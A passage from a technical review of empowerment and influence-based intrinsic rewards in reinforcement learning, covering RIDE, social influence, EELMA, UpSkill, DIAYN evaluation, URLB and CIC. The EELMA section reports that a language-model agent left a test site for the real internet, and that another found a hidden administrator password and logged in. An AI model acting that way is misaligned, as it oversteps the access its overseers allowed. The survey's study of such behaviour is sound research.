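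RIDE's reward doesn't fade with familiarity the way a curiosity reward does. Opening a door changes the features as much on the hundredth episode as on the first, so RIDE keeps rewarding it.

The size of a change and the information it carries can be very different. Suppose a moving walkway carries an agent two metres at every step, whatever the agent does. The agent's features include its position, because off the walkway it can choose where to go.

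| Situation | Size of change | Information between action and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moving walkway, actions have no effect | Large | 0 |
| Always opening the same door | Large | 0 |
| Two equally likely actions, outcomes a millimetre apart | Tiny | 1 bit |
| Two equally likely actions, outcomes ten metres apart | Large | 1 bit |

The agent has potential empowerment over the door, since it could have left it closed, but its actual behaviour sends no information. RIDE compares the world before and after the action, whereas mutual information compares what happened with what other actions would have caused. But RIDE avoids the problem of skills that differ by only a millimetre, much as LSD does.

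Raileanu and Rocktäschel mainly tested RIDE by adding it to a task reward. Of the five methods they compared, only RIDE solved the hardest tasks in grid worlds with a new layout every episode. The others included curiosity and two kinds of novelty reward. Novelty rewards work badly in these worlds because almost every state is new. The results support rewarding change, but Raileanu and Rocktäschel didn't compare RIDE with an information-based measure of influence.

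### Other agents

Influence can also mean changing what someone else does. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) reward agent $k$ for its effect on the action of each other agent $j$:

$$c^k=\sum_{j\ne k}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a^j\mid a^k,s^j)\,\|\,p(a^j\mid s^j)\big)$$

The first distribution describes what agent $j$ is likely to do after seeing $k$'s real action. To get the second, the method replaces $k$'s action with others it could have taken, works out how $j$ would have responded to each, and averages the results. Everything else that $j$ has seen and remembers stays the same.

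Suppose agent 1 either walks or stands still, with equal probability. Agent 2 goes north 90% of the time if agent 1 walks and 10% of the time if agent 1 stands still. Overall, agent 2 goes north half the time, so the reward is 0.53 bits for either action. This is the same value as for the light switch that fails one time in ten, because the average reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions.

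The agents also had a task. Their total reward was $\alpha e+\beta c$, where $e$ came from collecting apples. Five agents played two games in which selfish behaviour hurts the group. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and in Harvest, they stop growing back if the agents pick them too fast. The table gives the group's total reward at the end of training:

| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
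|---|---|---|
| Apples only | 89 | 485 |
| Apples and a dislike of unequal rewards (an earlier method) | 275 | 750 |
| Apples and influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Apples and influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Apples and influence estimated with a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

Every version with influence did better than rewarding apples alone, though no version beat the earlier method in both games. The earlier method lets agents see each other's rewards, but the influence reward doesn't require this. Two versions needed access to the other agents' policies during training. In the version with a learned model, each agent predicts the others' responses from the actions it has observed.

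In one run of Cleanup, an agent with the influence reward learned to move only when it was going after an apple. The others could learn from its movements about apples they couldn't see, so they had a reason to pay attention to it. The messaging result in Cleanup looks closer to reward-free learning, because in the best setting the part of the network that writes messages got no reward for apples. But the part that chooses movements was still trained with that reward.

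A listener rewarded for collecting apples will respond to a message only if doing so helps it collect them. Agents that responded more to messages collected more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues note that honest signals also depend on the agents meeting repeatedly, because listeners stop responding to an agent that misleads them.

Influence through actions has no such safeguard. Both games include a beam that deducts 50 points from its target, and making other agents run away also counts as influence. Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent may influence others in uncooperative ways. In a separate test, one agent could free another from a box or ignore the trapped agent and eat apples. It opened the box in 88% of episodes with the influence reward and in none without it. Gaining influence over the other agent also gave that agent more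 freedom in this test, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

### Measuring language-model agents

A language-model agent reads text and acts by writing text, such as a command to a web browser. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measure the influence of such agents but don't train them to increase it. Their method, EELMA, estimates how much a single action reveals about a randomly chosen later state, given the current state. It compares two contrastive scores, one that uses the action and one that doesn't.

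For text, $g$ has to ignore wording. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state, but a method that counts distinct texts treats them as different. EELMA converts each text into a list of numbers that should be similar for similar meanings. In a text-based grid world with varied wording, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for counting.

The agents were working on tasks, so estimated influence could be compared with task reward. The web tests used four models and the customer-service tests used three, all now well behind the best available.

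| Setting | Relation between influence and task reward |
|---|---|
| GitLab, Reddit and shop administration | Rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 |
| Online shopping | None |
| All four web settings together | Rank correlation of 0.39 |
| Airline customer service | Same ranking of the three models |
| Retail customer service | Reversed |

The exceptions show the measure's limits. Song and colleagues suggest that shopping depended more on reasoning about prices than on reaching the right page. In the Reddit tasks, one model left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its attempts, which increased its estimated influence but not its success. In retail, where every model failed at least 93% of the tasks, the smaller models invented invalid commands. Each command produced a different error message, and the measure counted these differences as influence.

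EELMA also can't separate an action's effect from what the action reveals about the agent's goal, because it has no access to that goal. Suppose an agent has to visit one of two pages and first writes itself a note saying which. The note doesn't change anything, but it can count as influence because it predicts where the agent will end up.

Song and colleagues also looked for moments when an agent gains a lot of influence. They hid a website's administrator password on one of its pages, and one model found it and logged in during 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. True mutual information can't be negative, so these numbers are better for comparing actions than for measuring bits. The method still distinguished valid from invalid logins without anyone labelling logins as important.

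### Training language models on skill information

Devan Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, do train on an influence objective. They start each prompt with a code from 1 to 5, such as "Strategy 3", and reward the model for writing an answer that depends on it. For a question $x$, a code $z$ and an answer made up of tokens $y_t$ (short pieces of text), the added reward is

$$r=\sum_t\log\frac{p(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})}{\frac15\sum_{z'=1}^{5}p(y_t\mid x,z',y_{<t})}$$

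where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. If a token has a probability of 80% under the chosen code and 5% under each of the others, the average is 20% and the token earns $\log_2 4=2$ bits.

UpSkill treats the total as an estimate of the mutual information between the code and the answer. But five codes carry at most 2.32 bits, and ten tokens like this one would total 20 bits. The total is too high because, as in DADS, the average includes codes that earlier steps have ruled out.

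The aim is to make a model's answers more varied when it can try a problem several times. In a toy arithmetic task, training only for correct answers made all five attempts the same, and 79% of problems had at least one correct attempt. With the added reward, that share rose to 90%, but the success rate of a single attempt fell from 79% to 39%.

On grade-school word problems, single attempts didn't get worse. The table shows the change in the share of 500 test problems that a model solved at least once in five attempts, in percentage points:

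| Training reward | Qwen 2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | +3.8 | +2.8 |
| Correct answers and skill information | +7.0 | +3.6 |
| Skill information only | +5.2 | +0.8 |
| Skill information only, with a penalty for straying from the original model | +4.0 | +2.4 |

The last two rows are the closest to reward-free training, because the models never learned which answers were right. But they already knew a lot of arithmetic, so the reward probably helped them use different methods they already had. The gains also depended on a high learning rate and on stopping early, and with 500 problems a difference of a point or two could be chance. A third, smaller model dropped 9.8 points when it trained on both rewards, but gained 5.2 when it was rewarded only for correct answers.

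In this method, the model's own words are both the action and the outcome. The model can therefore merely signal its code, for example by starting every answer under "Strategy 3" with the same phrase. VALOR was designed to prevent this kind of signalling. Devan Shah and colleagues also tried rewarding differences in meaning instead of wording, but this didn't help. The extra variety also didn't carry over to a programming test, where the Llama model trained with skill information did substantially worse than the original.

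## How can success be measured when there is no reward?

When an agent learns a task, researchers can compare its final score with other agents' scores. Without a task there is no agreed score, so they use four kinds of test. An agent can do well on any of these tests without having useful control over its environment.

| Test | What a good result shows | How an agent can get it without useful control |
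|---|---|---|
| The objective's own value (estimated bits, decoder accuracy, effective number of skills) | The decoder can tell the skills apart | By holding slightly different poses |
| State coverage | The agent gets to many places | By drifting at random |
| Named behaviours or achievements | The agent does things that people recognise | By learning to stay upright because a fall ends the episode |
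| Similarity to human play | The agent sees what human players see | By playing a game that looks much the same however one plays it |

Researchers can also give the agent a task afterwards, but the result then depends on the task and on how the agent learns it.

### Why more bits may not mean more control

The estimate of influence that the agent maximises can be a misleading measure of success, because a better decoder, a larger set of codes or tiny differences between skills can raise it.

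In *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated ant with DIAYN and 10 codes. The decoder's best guess was right 81% of the time, but the average reward was −0.84, below the zero it would get for blind guessing. The decoder must have been far too confident when it was wrong. A decoder with the same accuracy that always gave its best guess a probability of 81% and divided the rest evenly would get 2.0 bits, so the estimate would rise without any change in how the ant moved.

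To test the skills more directly, Choi and colleagues show the decoder a target state, run the skill it picks and measure how far the agent ends up from the target. For robots, they took the targets from expert controllers moving at various velocities and compared only the velocities. These are the results for a simulated humanoid, trained with DIAYN and a method for relabelling old experience:

| Number of codes | Average reward | Decoder accuracy | Squared error in velocity |
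|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.86 | 95% | 0.31 |
| 20 | 2.25 | 92% | 0.18 |
| 50 | 2.85 | 89% | 0.55 |
| 200 | 3.45 | 77% | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 3.40 | 76% | 1.57 |

When the number of codes increased from 20 to 200, the reward rose by half while the error more than quadrupled. Accuracy is also hard to compare across different numbers of codes, because picking the right code from a longer list is harder. A decoder that is right 90% of the time with two codes shows 0.53 bits of influence, while one that is right half the time with 1,000 codes shows about 4 bits, if its errors are evenly spread.

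The effective number of skills has the same problem, since it is the average reward in other units. Strouse and colleagues admit that the benefit of having more skills isn't obvious, so they also tested whether their agent could reach each cell of the four rooms, using the skill that the decoder judged most likely to end there. Agents with more skills reached more of the cells.

Tiny differences are a particular problem when the state consists of many numbers. *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a decoder can then identify every skill from a few of those numbers, even if the skills are otherwise alike. *Braxlines* (2021), a software toolkit, includes a measure that doesn't need a decoder. It sorts one chosen quantity, such as forward speed, into bins, then calculates the entropy of the values for all skills together and subtracts the average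 entropy of the individual skills. The result is 1 bit if one skill runs forwards and another backwards, and zero if both stand still in different poses. The bins also set a minimum size for the differences that count, but someone has to choose the quantity and the bin width.

Even an estimate of influence that rises throughout training is weak evidence of success. In the robot experiments of *Scaling Empowered Agents*, the estimate rose for SEE and for every altered version of it, including versions whose ant never learned to go to the middle of its arena. With Mohamed and Rezende's method, the estimates were very high at the start of training and then unstable, while the ant barely moved. The paper warns that the sizes of such estimates aren't comparable across methods, and instead judges the agents by their distance from the centre, the ball or the blocks.

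### Coverage and named behaviours

*CIC* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent with four skills on a $10\times10$ grid. The agent can reach the maximum mutual information of 2 bits by stepping to four neighbouring cells, which leaves most of the grid unexplored. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) makes the same point with two sets of four skills that have equal mutual information, although one set explores more. Measuring coverage distinguishes the two sets.

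*Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which follows METRA's. The researchers draw 48 skills at random, run each for a fixed number of steps and measure the share of floor cells that the robot visits. For the ant, they include only cells in a square that extends 30 units from the centre in each direction, because the goals of the later tasks lie inside it.

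Coverage doesn't measure control, since an agent blown around a grid by wind can visit every cell without influencing where it goes. Coverage also depends on the period over which it is measured. The 539 squares that the ball reached in *Scaling Empowered Agents* include every square it entered at any time during training, so a square it rolled into once by accident counts as much as one the ant can reliably send it to.

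Named behaviours are easier to interpret, but someone has to decide which ones to look for. A researcher who watches hundreds of skills will probably find some that look purposeful, so a video shows that a behaviour is possible but not how common it is. Counting achievements from a set list avoids this problem, but the list can favour a particular method, as Crafter's favours an agent trained to change its inventory.

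Another option is to record how much of a game's usual reward the agent earns by accident. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) notes that this works in a game like Mario, where the agent can see more only by making progress. This measure may fail in a world with many different things to do.

### An early comparison with human players

Matusch and colleagues wanted to compare intrinsic rewards without training a new agent for each one. They recorded the experience of seven existing agents, none of which maximised empowerment, and afterwards calculated each one's score on three measures. One agent did nothing, one acted at random and one learned from the game's reward. The other four used two curiosity methods, ICM and random network distillation, each with and without the game's reward.

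All seven agents played three Atari games (Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge) for 100 million frames each. Five of them also played a Minecraft tree-chopping task for 12 million frames. This gave 26 agent-game pairs.

To make the calculations possible, the researchers shrank each image to $8\times8$ pixels with four levels of brightness. They then counted how often each image and action led to each next image, and used the counts to calculate:

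- input entropy, or how evenly the agent's experience was spread over different images;
- information gain, or how much the agent's experience narrowed down an initially uniform belief about which image follows each image and action;
- empowerment, as the mutual information between the agent's action and the next image, given the current one. This is effective empowerment with a horizon of one step.

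For human similarity, they divided the number of different images that both the agent and human players had seen by the number that either had seen. These are the correlations across all 26 pairs:

| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | – |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

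Matusch and colleagues conclude that intrinsic rewards may be a better guide than task rewards for building agents that behave like people. The table supports this for input entropy and information gain, but empowerment did no better than task reward.

Some correlations depended heavily on how the quantities were measured. Information gain correlated with human similarity at 0.79 when each kind of transition counted only once, but at −0.36 when repeats also counted. With another standard measure of similarity, the correlation between task reward and human similarity fell from 0.67 to 0.26, while empowerment's stayed at 0.66.

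The human recordings were also small, at about 250,000 frames per Atari game. If a player saw 250,000 different images and an agent saw all of them plus 9.75 million others, their similarity would be only 2.5%. The highest similarity was 3.5% in Breakout and 0.004% in Minecraft.

A more serious problem is the agent that did nothing. It scored at or near the bottom on every measure, which makes the measures appear to rise together. Without this agent, the published values give very different correlations with human similarity:

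| Game | Empowerment, all agents | Empowerment, without the inactive agent | Input entropy, all agents | Input entropy, without the inactive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Seaquest | 0.4 | −0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Six agents per game are too few to show that empowerment goes with less human-like play. But much of the positive correlation between the two in these games came from the difference between acting and doing nothing. In Seaquest, the agent trained on the game's reward had the most empowerment of any agent and the least human similarity of the six active agents. In Breakout, the random agent had the most empowerment, because nearly every action moves the paddle and the agent used all its actions freely.

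The study therefore gives little reason to use one-step empowerment as a sign of human-like behaviour. It also can't show how an agent trained to maximise empowerment would play. Later researchers have measured human exploration directly in experiments.

### Trying to reproduce DIAYN

Božić and colleagues (2022) compared the theory behind VIC, DIAYN and VALOR, but ran experiments only with DIAYN. They checked their program against the original and trained 50 skills in each of several simulated worlds.

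Most of the skills succeeded at balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car out of a valley and controlling a one-legged hopper, and they did so in different ways. One hopper skill took long strides forward, while another tiptoed on the spot. The researchers could not reproduce the original results with the half cheetah, which only held poses, or with the ant.

Božić and colleagues explain the difference partly by what happens after a failure. When the hopper or the pole falls, the episode ends. Skills that end in a fall are hard to tell apart because falls look much alike, so the agent has to learn to balance. The half cheetah's episode continues even if it is lying on its back, and its state of 17 numbers allows for many recognisable positions that it can hold.

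Eysenbach and colleagues, who invented DIAYN, had already used it to teach a half cheetah to run, and Achiam and colleagues got a similar result when they reimplemented it to compare it with VALOR. Božić and colleagues don't say how many times they repeated the training, so bad luck could have contributed to their failure. They also counted a behaviour as meaningful only if it resembled the best policy for the usual task, a standard that reward-free learning was meant to do without. But their results are good evidence that success on the hopper doesn't carry over to a robot that can fail without ending the episode.

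### Choices that can decide a result

Laskin and colleagues tested the effect of ending episodes early. They used two versions of the hopper, one from OpenAI Gym, where the episode ends when the robot loses its balance, and one from DeepMind Control, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps. They compared DIAYN with a curiosity method and with an agent that received a fixed reward of 1 at every step.

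In the Gym version, the agent with the constant reward scored higher than DIAYN on the benchmark's usual reward, just by learning to stand. In the DeepMind version, both scored close to zero, while the curiosity agent did better. The rule about falling had therefore given DIAYN much of the guidance it seemed not to need. Laskin and colleagues treat the benchmark reward as a rough measure of varied behaviour. That is doubtful, because an agent that only stood got the highest score. But the experiment does show why an agent rewarded only for surviving is a useful comparison.

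The variables that the decoder sees can matter just as much, so a comparison is fair only if every method gets the same help. *Scaling Empowered Agents* gives the same help to the two older methods it tests, and *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions* compares its method with DIAYN and DADS both with and without expert-chosen variables.

Testing skills from a single starting state can hide the fact that they work only from that state, as METRA's results with the quadruped showed. Running many test episodes doesn't help if they all start the same way. *Scaling Empowered Agents* averages its results over 128 episodes, but in the block world the gripper and the blocks start in the same places every time.

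Training takes so much computing that researchers often repeat it only a few times. One run of Strouse and colleagues' method on a single Atari game took about four days and 9,600 processor hours, and they did three runs per game. They partly made up for this by pooling 57 games. In the four rooms, where runs took less computing, they did 20 but reported only the better half. If results follow a bell curve, the better half averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the true mean, so this choice favours methods whose results vary more. Their exploration bonus increased the variation. Reporting the better half can't explain the whole improvement, because agents without the bonus never got past 30 skills.

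### What a convincing test should contain

- A measure of control that doesn't depend on the agent's own decoder, such as how accurately it reaches given targets, alongside the estimate in bits.
- Coverage by the finished skills, measured separately from everything the agent visited during training.
- The same variables, number of codes and training experience for every method, and a version in which the decoder sees everything.
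- Starting states that the agent didn't train on.
- Comparisons with an agent that acts at random and one that gets a reward only for surviving, ideally in episodes of fixed length.
- Results from every run, including how often each named behaviour occurs.

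## Does learning to influence the world help with later tasks?

In 2013 Salge and colleagues proposed that an agent seeking empowerment without being given a task will behave in ways that help with a range of later goals. They didn't consider the evidence conclusive at the time, and noted that such a general hypothesis may be testable only in particular scenarios.

An influence objective could help an agent with later tasks by giving it skills to choose from, leading it to a state from which many tasks are easy, or leaving it with a policy that learns new tasks faster than a random one. The theorems deal with skills and starting states, while most of the experiments test how fast the agent learns afterwards.

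### What a set of skills can guarantee

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) describes each policy by its state distribution $\rho(s)$, the share of time the agent spends in each state, with early steps counting for more. If the reward depends only on the state, the policy's average reward is $\sum_s\rho(s)\,r(s)$.

An agent can mix two policies to get any state distribution between theirs, so the possible distributions form a solid shape with flat sides and corners. Every reward has at least one best policy whose distribution is at a corner, and each corner is best for some reward. An agent would therefore need a skill for each corner to have a ready-made skill for every possible task.

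Skills that maximise the mutual information $I(S;Z)$ all lie at corners, so each is the best policy for some task. But there can be as many as $|\mathcal A|^{|\mathcal S|}$ corners, and apart from special cases with ties, the objective produces at most $|\mathcal S|$ distinct skills, however many codes are used. For a $5\times5$ grid with five actions, these limits are about $3\times10^{17}$ corners and 25 skills.

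The objective leaves out any policy whose state distribution is closer to the average than the others are, measured by KL divergence. Suppose an agent can follow any of three policies in a world with three states:

| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | KL divergence from the average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.447 bits |
| B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.447 bits |
| C | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.064 bits |

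The mutual information is highest when the agent uses A and B equally often and never uses C. If a later task gives a reward only in state 3, C would earn twice as much as either of the learned skills.

Eysenbach and colleagues also proved a more encouraging result. Suppose an agent starts with a state distribution $\rho$, learns the reward $r$ and changes its distribution to $\rho^*$. It loses any reward by which it falls short of the best policy, and it pays a cost for the size of the change. For the best possible start and the worst possible reward, the total is

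$$\min_{\rho}\max_{r}\min_{\rho^*}\Big[\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho)\Big]=\max_{p(z)} I(S;Z)$$

In the worst case, the rewards are so large that the agent has to go all the way to the best policy. Its penalty for adapting is then the KL divergence between that policy and its starting point. The best starting point minimises the distance to the furthest corner, and it turns out to be the average state distribution of the skills. In the example, this average is 45%, 45% and 10%. A and B are both 0.447 bits from it, and any other starting point would be further from at least one of them.

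The guarantee applies to an idealised agent that can move directly from one state distribution to another. A real agent first has to find out which actions produce the new distribution, and this is often the hardest part of learning a task. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge this. The guarantee also concerns the worst possible reward, so a different starting point might be better for the tasks an agent usually gets.

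### Choosing where to wait

These results assume a fixed starting state. Ji and colleagues extend them to an agent that can choose where to be when the task arrives. If $\mathcal P(s)$ is the set of state distributions the agent can produce from $s$, its potential empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\min_q\max_{p\in\mathcal P(s)}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

This is the radius of the set, like the radius of the smallest circle that contains a group of points. If an agent could follow only the three policies in the table from some state, the radius would be 0.447 bits. An agent that seeks potential empowerment goes to the state with the largest radius.

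Ji and colleagues describe such states as central. But the centre in the formula is $q$, a distribution over states rather than a place. Strictly, the theorem is about how different the agent's possible futures are from one another. In an open room, these futures differ most when the agent starts in the middle, but the most empowered state isn't always in the middle of the map.

In a small experiment, an agent on a $5\times5$ grid starts at the bottom of a hallway, with a key at the top. It can enter the areas on either side only if it carries the key. The agent goes to the top, picks up the key and returns to the middle of the grid, although it receives no reward for the key or for entering the new areas. This is a clear case of preparation, but the program had an exact model of how the grid worked.

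Doorways can also score highly. Ji and colleagues explain this by counting the attempts an agent needs to reach a given state. Suppose four skills each lead to a different room. An agent that picks a skill at random for every attempt needs four attempts on average to reach a particular room, while one that sticks to the right skill needs one. The agent's empowerment is the difference between the logarithms of these two numbers, $\log_2 4-\log_2 1=2$ bits. It is high wherever committing to one skill saves a lot of time, as it does at a doorway between two areas.

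In $8\times8$ grids divided by a wall, the scores depended on how far ahead the agent looked. When it looked one step ahead on average, an opening in the middle of the wall scored highly, but an opening at the end scored lower than the middle of each side. When it looked 19 steps ahead on average, the opening scored highly wherever it was.

### A guaranteed benefit

To connect empowerment with reward, Ji and colleagues suppose that the agent knows nothing about the task in advance. They draw a separate reward for each state from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a variance equal to the number of states. (With this variance, splitting every state into two equal halves doesn't change what the skills can earn.) The agent then uses whichever skill earns the most. Its average reward $J$, taken over all the tasks it might get, satisfies

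$$J(s)\ \ge\ \frac{I(Z;S_+\mid s)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}},\qquad c\approx0.8$$

with the information in nats. Each bit of influence therefore guarantees an average reward of about 0.34. An agent with only one behaviour would average zero, since its reward is as likely to be negative as positive.

The guarantee is usually far below what the agent would get. The table gives both for skills that each lead to a different outcome with certainty, counting only the outcomes as states:

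| Number of outcomes | Influence | Guaranteed average reward | Actual average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.69 | 2.06 |
| 16 | 4 bits | 1.37 | 7.06 |

Ji and colleagues found the same pattern in their small examples. The bound loosened as they added outcomes and tightened as the agent's control became more reliable.

This theorem is the best theoretical support for the hypothesis of Salge and colleagues. It assumes that an agent can choose among skills it has already learned, whereas the result of Eysenbach and colleagues assumes that the agent can change its state distribution at will. But the theorem also assumes that the agent knows immediately which skill is best. An agent with thousands of skills might spend a long time finding the right one, and the bound doesn't include that time.

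### When more influence doesn't help

A lower bound doesn't guarantee that a state with more empowerment is more useful for later tasks. Ji and colleagues compare two starting states. From the first, the agent can reliably reach either of two outcomes. From the second, it can aim for any of three, but it succeeds only 77% of the time and otherwise ends up at one of the other two. The first state has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 0.57 bits, so an agent that seeks empowerment chooses the first. But they calculate that the second is more useful for later tasks.

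This particular example depends on how they scale the rewards. Because the variance equals the number of outcomes, it is 2 in one case and 3 in the other. If every outcome's reward has a variance of 1, the two reliable outcomes come out slightly ahead. The general point survives, since a small increase in reliability reverses the order again:

| Outcomes | Chance of reaching the intended one | Influence | Average reward of the best skill (variance 1) |
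|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1 bit | 0.56 |
| 3 | 77% | 0.57 bits | 0.55 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.66 bits | 0.59 |

Continuous worlds pose a greater problem. In most real tasks, nearby states have similar rewards, so a robot that stops a millimetre from its target does almost as well as one that hits it. Ji and colleagues prove that an agent can then have any amount of empowerment and gain almost nothing from it. Suppose the agent can choose among 1,024 end points, all within a circle of radius 1 cm, and the discount factor is 0.9. Its empowerment is $0.9\times\log_2 1024=9$ bits. If the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, the best skill can earn at most 0.018 more than the worst. With infinitely many end points, the empowerment is infinite, but the difference in reward is still at most 0.018.

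This is the theory behind the skills that differ only by a millimetre, which METRA and similar methods avoid by rewarding distance.

The benefit can also disappear in a world with separate states, if the rewards depend on something the agent can't control from where it is. Suppose a robot can stand at a panel with ten switches or next to a single valve. The panel offers 1,024 patterns, or 10 bits of influence, and the valve offers 1 bit. If every possible task involves the valve, the robot is better off next to it, but a robot that seeks empowerment will go to the panel.

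The guarantee for $J$ rules out such cases by assuming that the rewards of all states vary equally and independently. Ji and colleagues show that without this assumption, the guaranteed reward is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards in their least variable direction, so it can fall to zero however much influence the agent has. They conclude that empowerment gives only "a partial answer" to the hypothesis and that future objectives will have to account for the structure of rewards.

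### The price of keeping options open

Once an agent knows its task, staying in an empowered state usually costs it reward. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, measure this cost by adding a condition to the usual definition:

$$\max_{p(a_{1:h}\mid s)} I(A_{1:h};S_h\mid s)\quad\text{with}\quad \mathbb{E}[Q(s,A_{1:h})]\ge\bar Q_s$$

$Q$ is the agent's expected total reward if it carries out a sequence of $h$ actions and then acts as well as possible. The agent may consider only ways of choosing actions that earn at least $\bar Q_s$ on average.

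They tested this on a $9\times9$ grid where the agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. A fifth of its moves go sideways by accident. With a horizon of two steps and no condition, average empowerment was 1.93 bits. An agent that chose its next two actions from the distribution that gives this empowerment, and then took the best route, would score 1.78 points less than one that took the best route from the start. As the condition became stricter, both this gap and the empowerment fell towards zero, because fewer action sequences were good enough.

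In another world, the shortest route to the goal went through a narrow tunnel. An agent that gave the goal a weight of 0.03 relative to empowerment stopped at the entrance. At 0.04 it stopped one cell inside, and at 0.17 it went through to the goal. Catenacci Volpi and Polani compare the hesitant agent to one that isn't sure its goal will stay the same. Waiting outside the tunnel is sensible if the goal is likely to move, but otherwise the agent fails its task. This supports the hypothesis for agents whose tasks are unknown or often change, and gives a reason to stop seeking empowerment once a task is settled.

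### A benchmark for later tasks

By 2021 researchers had proposed many methods to prepare agents for later tasks, but they had used different robots, tasks and learning algorithms. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB) to compare the methods. An agent first trains for up to 2 million steps on an intrinsic reward. It then keeps its networks and trains for 100,000 steps on a task.

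The benchmark has three simulated robots with four tasks each. A two-legged walker has to stand, walk, run and flip, a four-legged robot has to stand, walk, run and jump, and an arm has to reach four different places. The researchers tested eight methods with the same underlying learning algorithm, and ran each one ten times per task:

| Type | Methods | What the agent gets a reward for |
|---|---|---|
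| Curiosity | ICM, Disagreement, random network distillation | Errors or uncertainty in a prediction |
| Coverage | APT, ProtoRL | Being in states unlike the others in its experience |
| Skills | DIAYN, SMM, APS | Recognisable skills, combined with coverage in SMM and APS |

A score of 100% means the agent did as well as one that had trained on the task itself for 2 million steps. The best methods reached between 40% and 70%. Curiosity and coverage methods both did better overall than skill methods, and no skill method had the highest average score on any task. APT and ProtoRL did best when the agents received exact joint positions and speeds, and ICM did best when they received images.

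Reward-free training didn't always help with later tasks. With exact states as input, an agent that started from random networks did about as well as most agents that had reward-free training. Reward-free training helped more when the input was images, which suggests that much of the benefit came from learning to interpret them. Longer training didn't reliably help either. In 9 of 18 comparisons, each covering one type of method, one robot and one kind of input, later performance stayed the same or got worse as reward-free training went on.

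These results are evidence against the skill-learning methods of 2021, but they provide little evidence about empowerment in Salge and colleagues' sense. None of the eight methods sought states with high potential empowerment. Only DIAYN relied on recognisable skills without a coverage reward, and it tends to learn poses when episodes can't end early, which was the case here. Most of the tasks also require vigorous movement, which coverage rewards directly encourage.

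### Does CIC rescue the objective?

Laskin and colleagues responded to the benchmark in 2022 with a new skill method, CIC. They argued that the objective was sound and that earlier methods had estimated it badly. With few codes, a decoder can recognise every skill even if the agent does very little. CIC instead uses codes made up of 64 numbers, and writes the mutual information as

$$I(\tau;Z)=H(\tau)-H(\tau\mid Z)$$

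where $\tau$ is a pair of consecutive states. The first term rewards varied behaviour directly. A contrastive network learns features of $\tau$ by matching each pair of states with its code. To estimate the entropy $H(\tau)$, the method measures how far each pair is from its nearest neighbours in these features.

When given a task, the agent tries out a few codes for 4,000 steps, keeps the best one and trains on the task for the remaining 96,000. CIC scored 79% higher than APS, the best earlier skill method, and 18% higher than ProtoRL, the best earlier method of any type.

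At first sight, this supports the influence objective. But Laskin and colleagues also tested four versions of the reward. Three of them added something to the entropy term, and the "decoder's score" version is the one that completes the mutual information. These are average scores on the walker and the four-legged robot, where 1 corresponds to 100% on the benchmark:

| Reward | Walker | Four-legged robot | Average |
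|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and the decoder's score | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Entropy and similarity between states and code | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Entropy and the decoder's uncertainty | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Entropy alone | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The version closest to mutual information did worst, so CIC uses entropy alone, which rewards the agent for coverage but not for making its skills recognisable. The skills still shape the features in which the method measures coverage. In a test on the four-legged robot, the agent failed to learn useful behaviour both without the contrastive training and when the decoder's score was its only reward.

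CIC's success is therefore evidence that information about skills helps an agent learn good features, not that influence is a good reward. Zheng and colleagues' later experiments with METRA support the same conclusion.

Later in 2022, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* reported nearly optimal scores on the image version of the benchmark. The paper also points out that the environment is almost the same in both phases, which is a weakness in the test because it makes it easier for an agent to learn a model of the world and reuse it. A high score may mainly show that the agent knows how its body moves. In the paper's experiments, reward-free training still helped on another benchmark, which changed the appearance and behaviour of the environment.

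### Practising empowerment before a task

*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* tests the hypothesis more directly, by first training agents to seek empowered states and then giving them tasks. Since a fixed horizon can be too short or too long, it adds up empowerment over many horizons:

$$\mathfrak{E}_\lambda(s)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lambda^{n-1}\,\mathfrak{E}_n(s)$$

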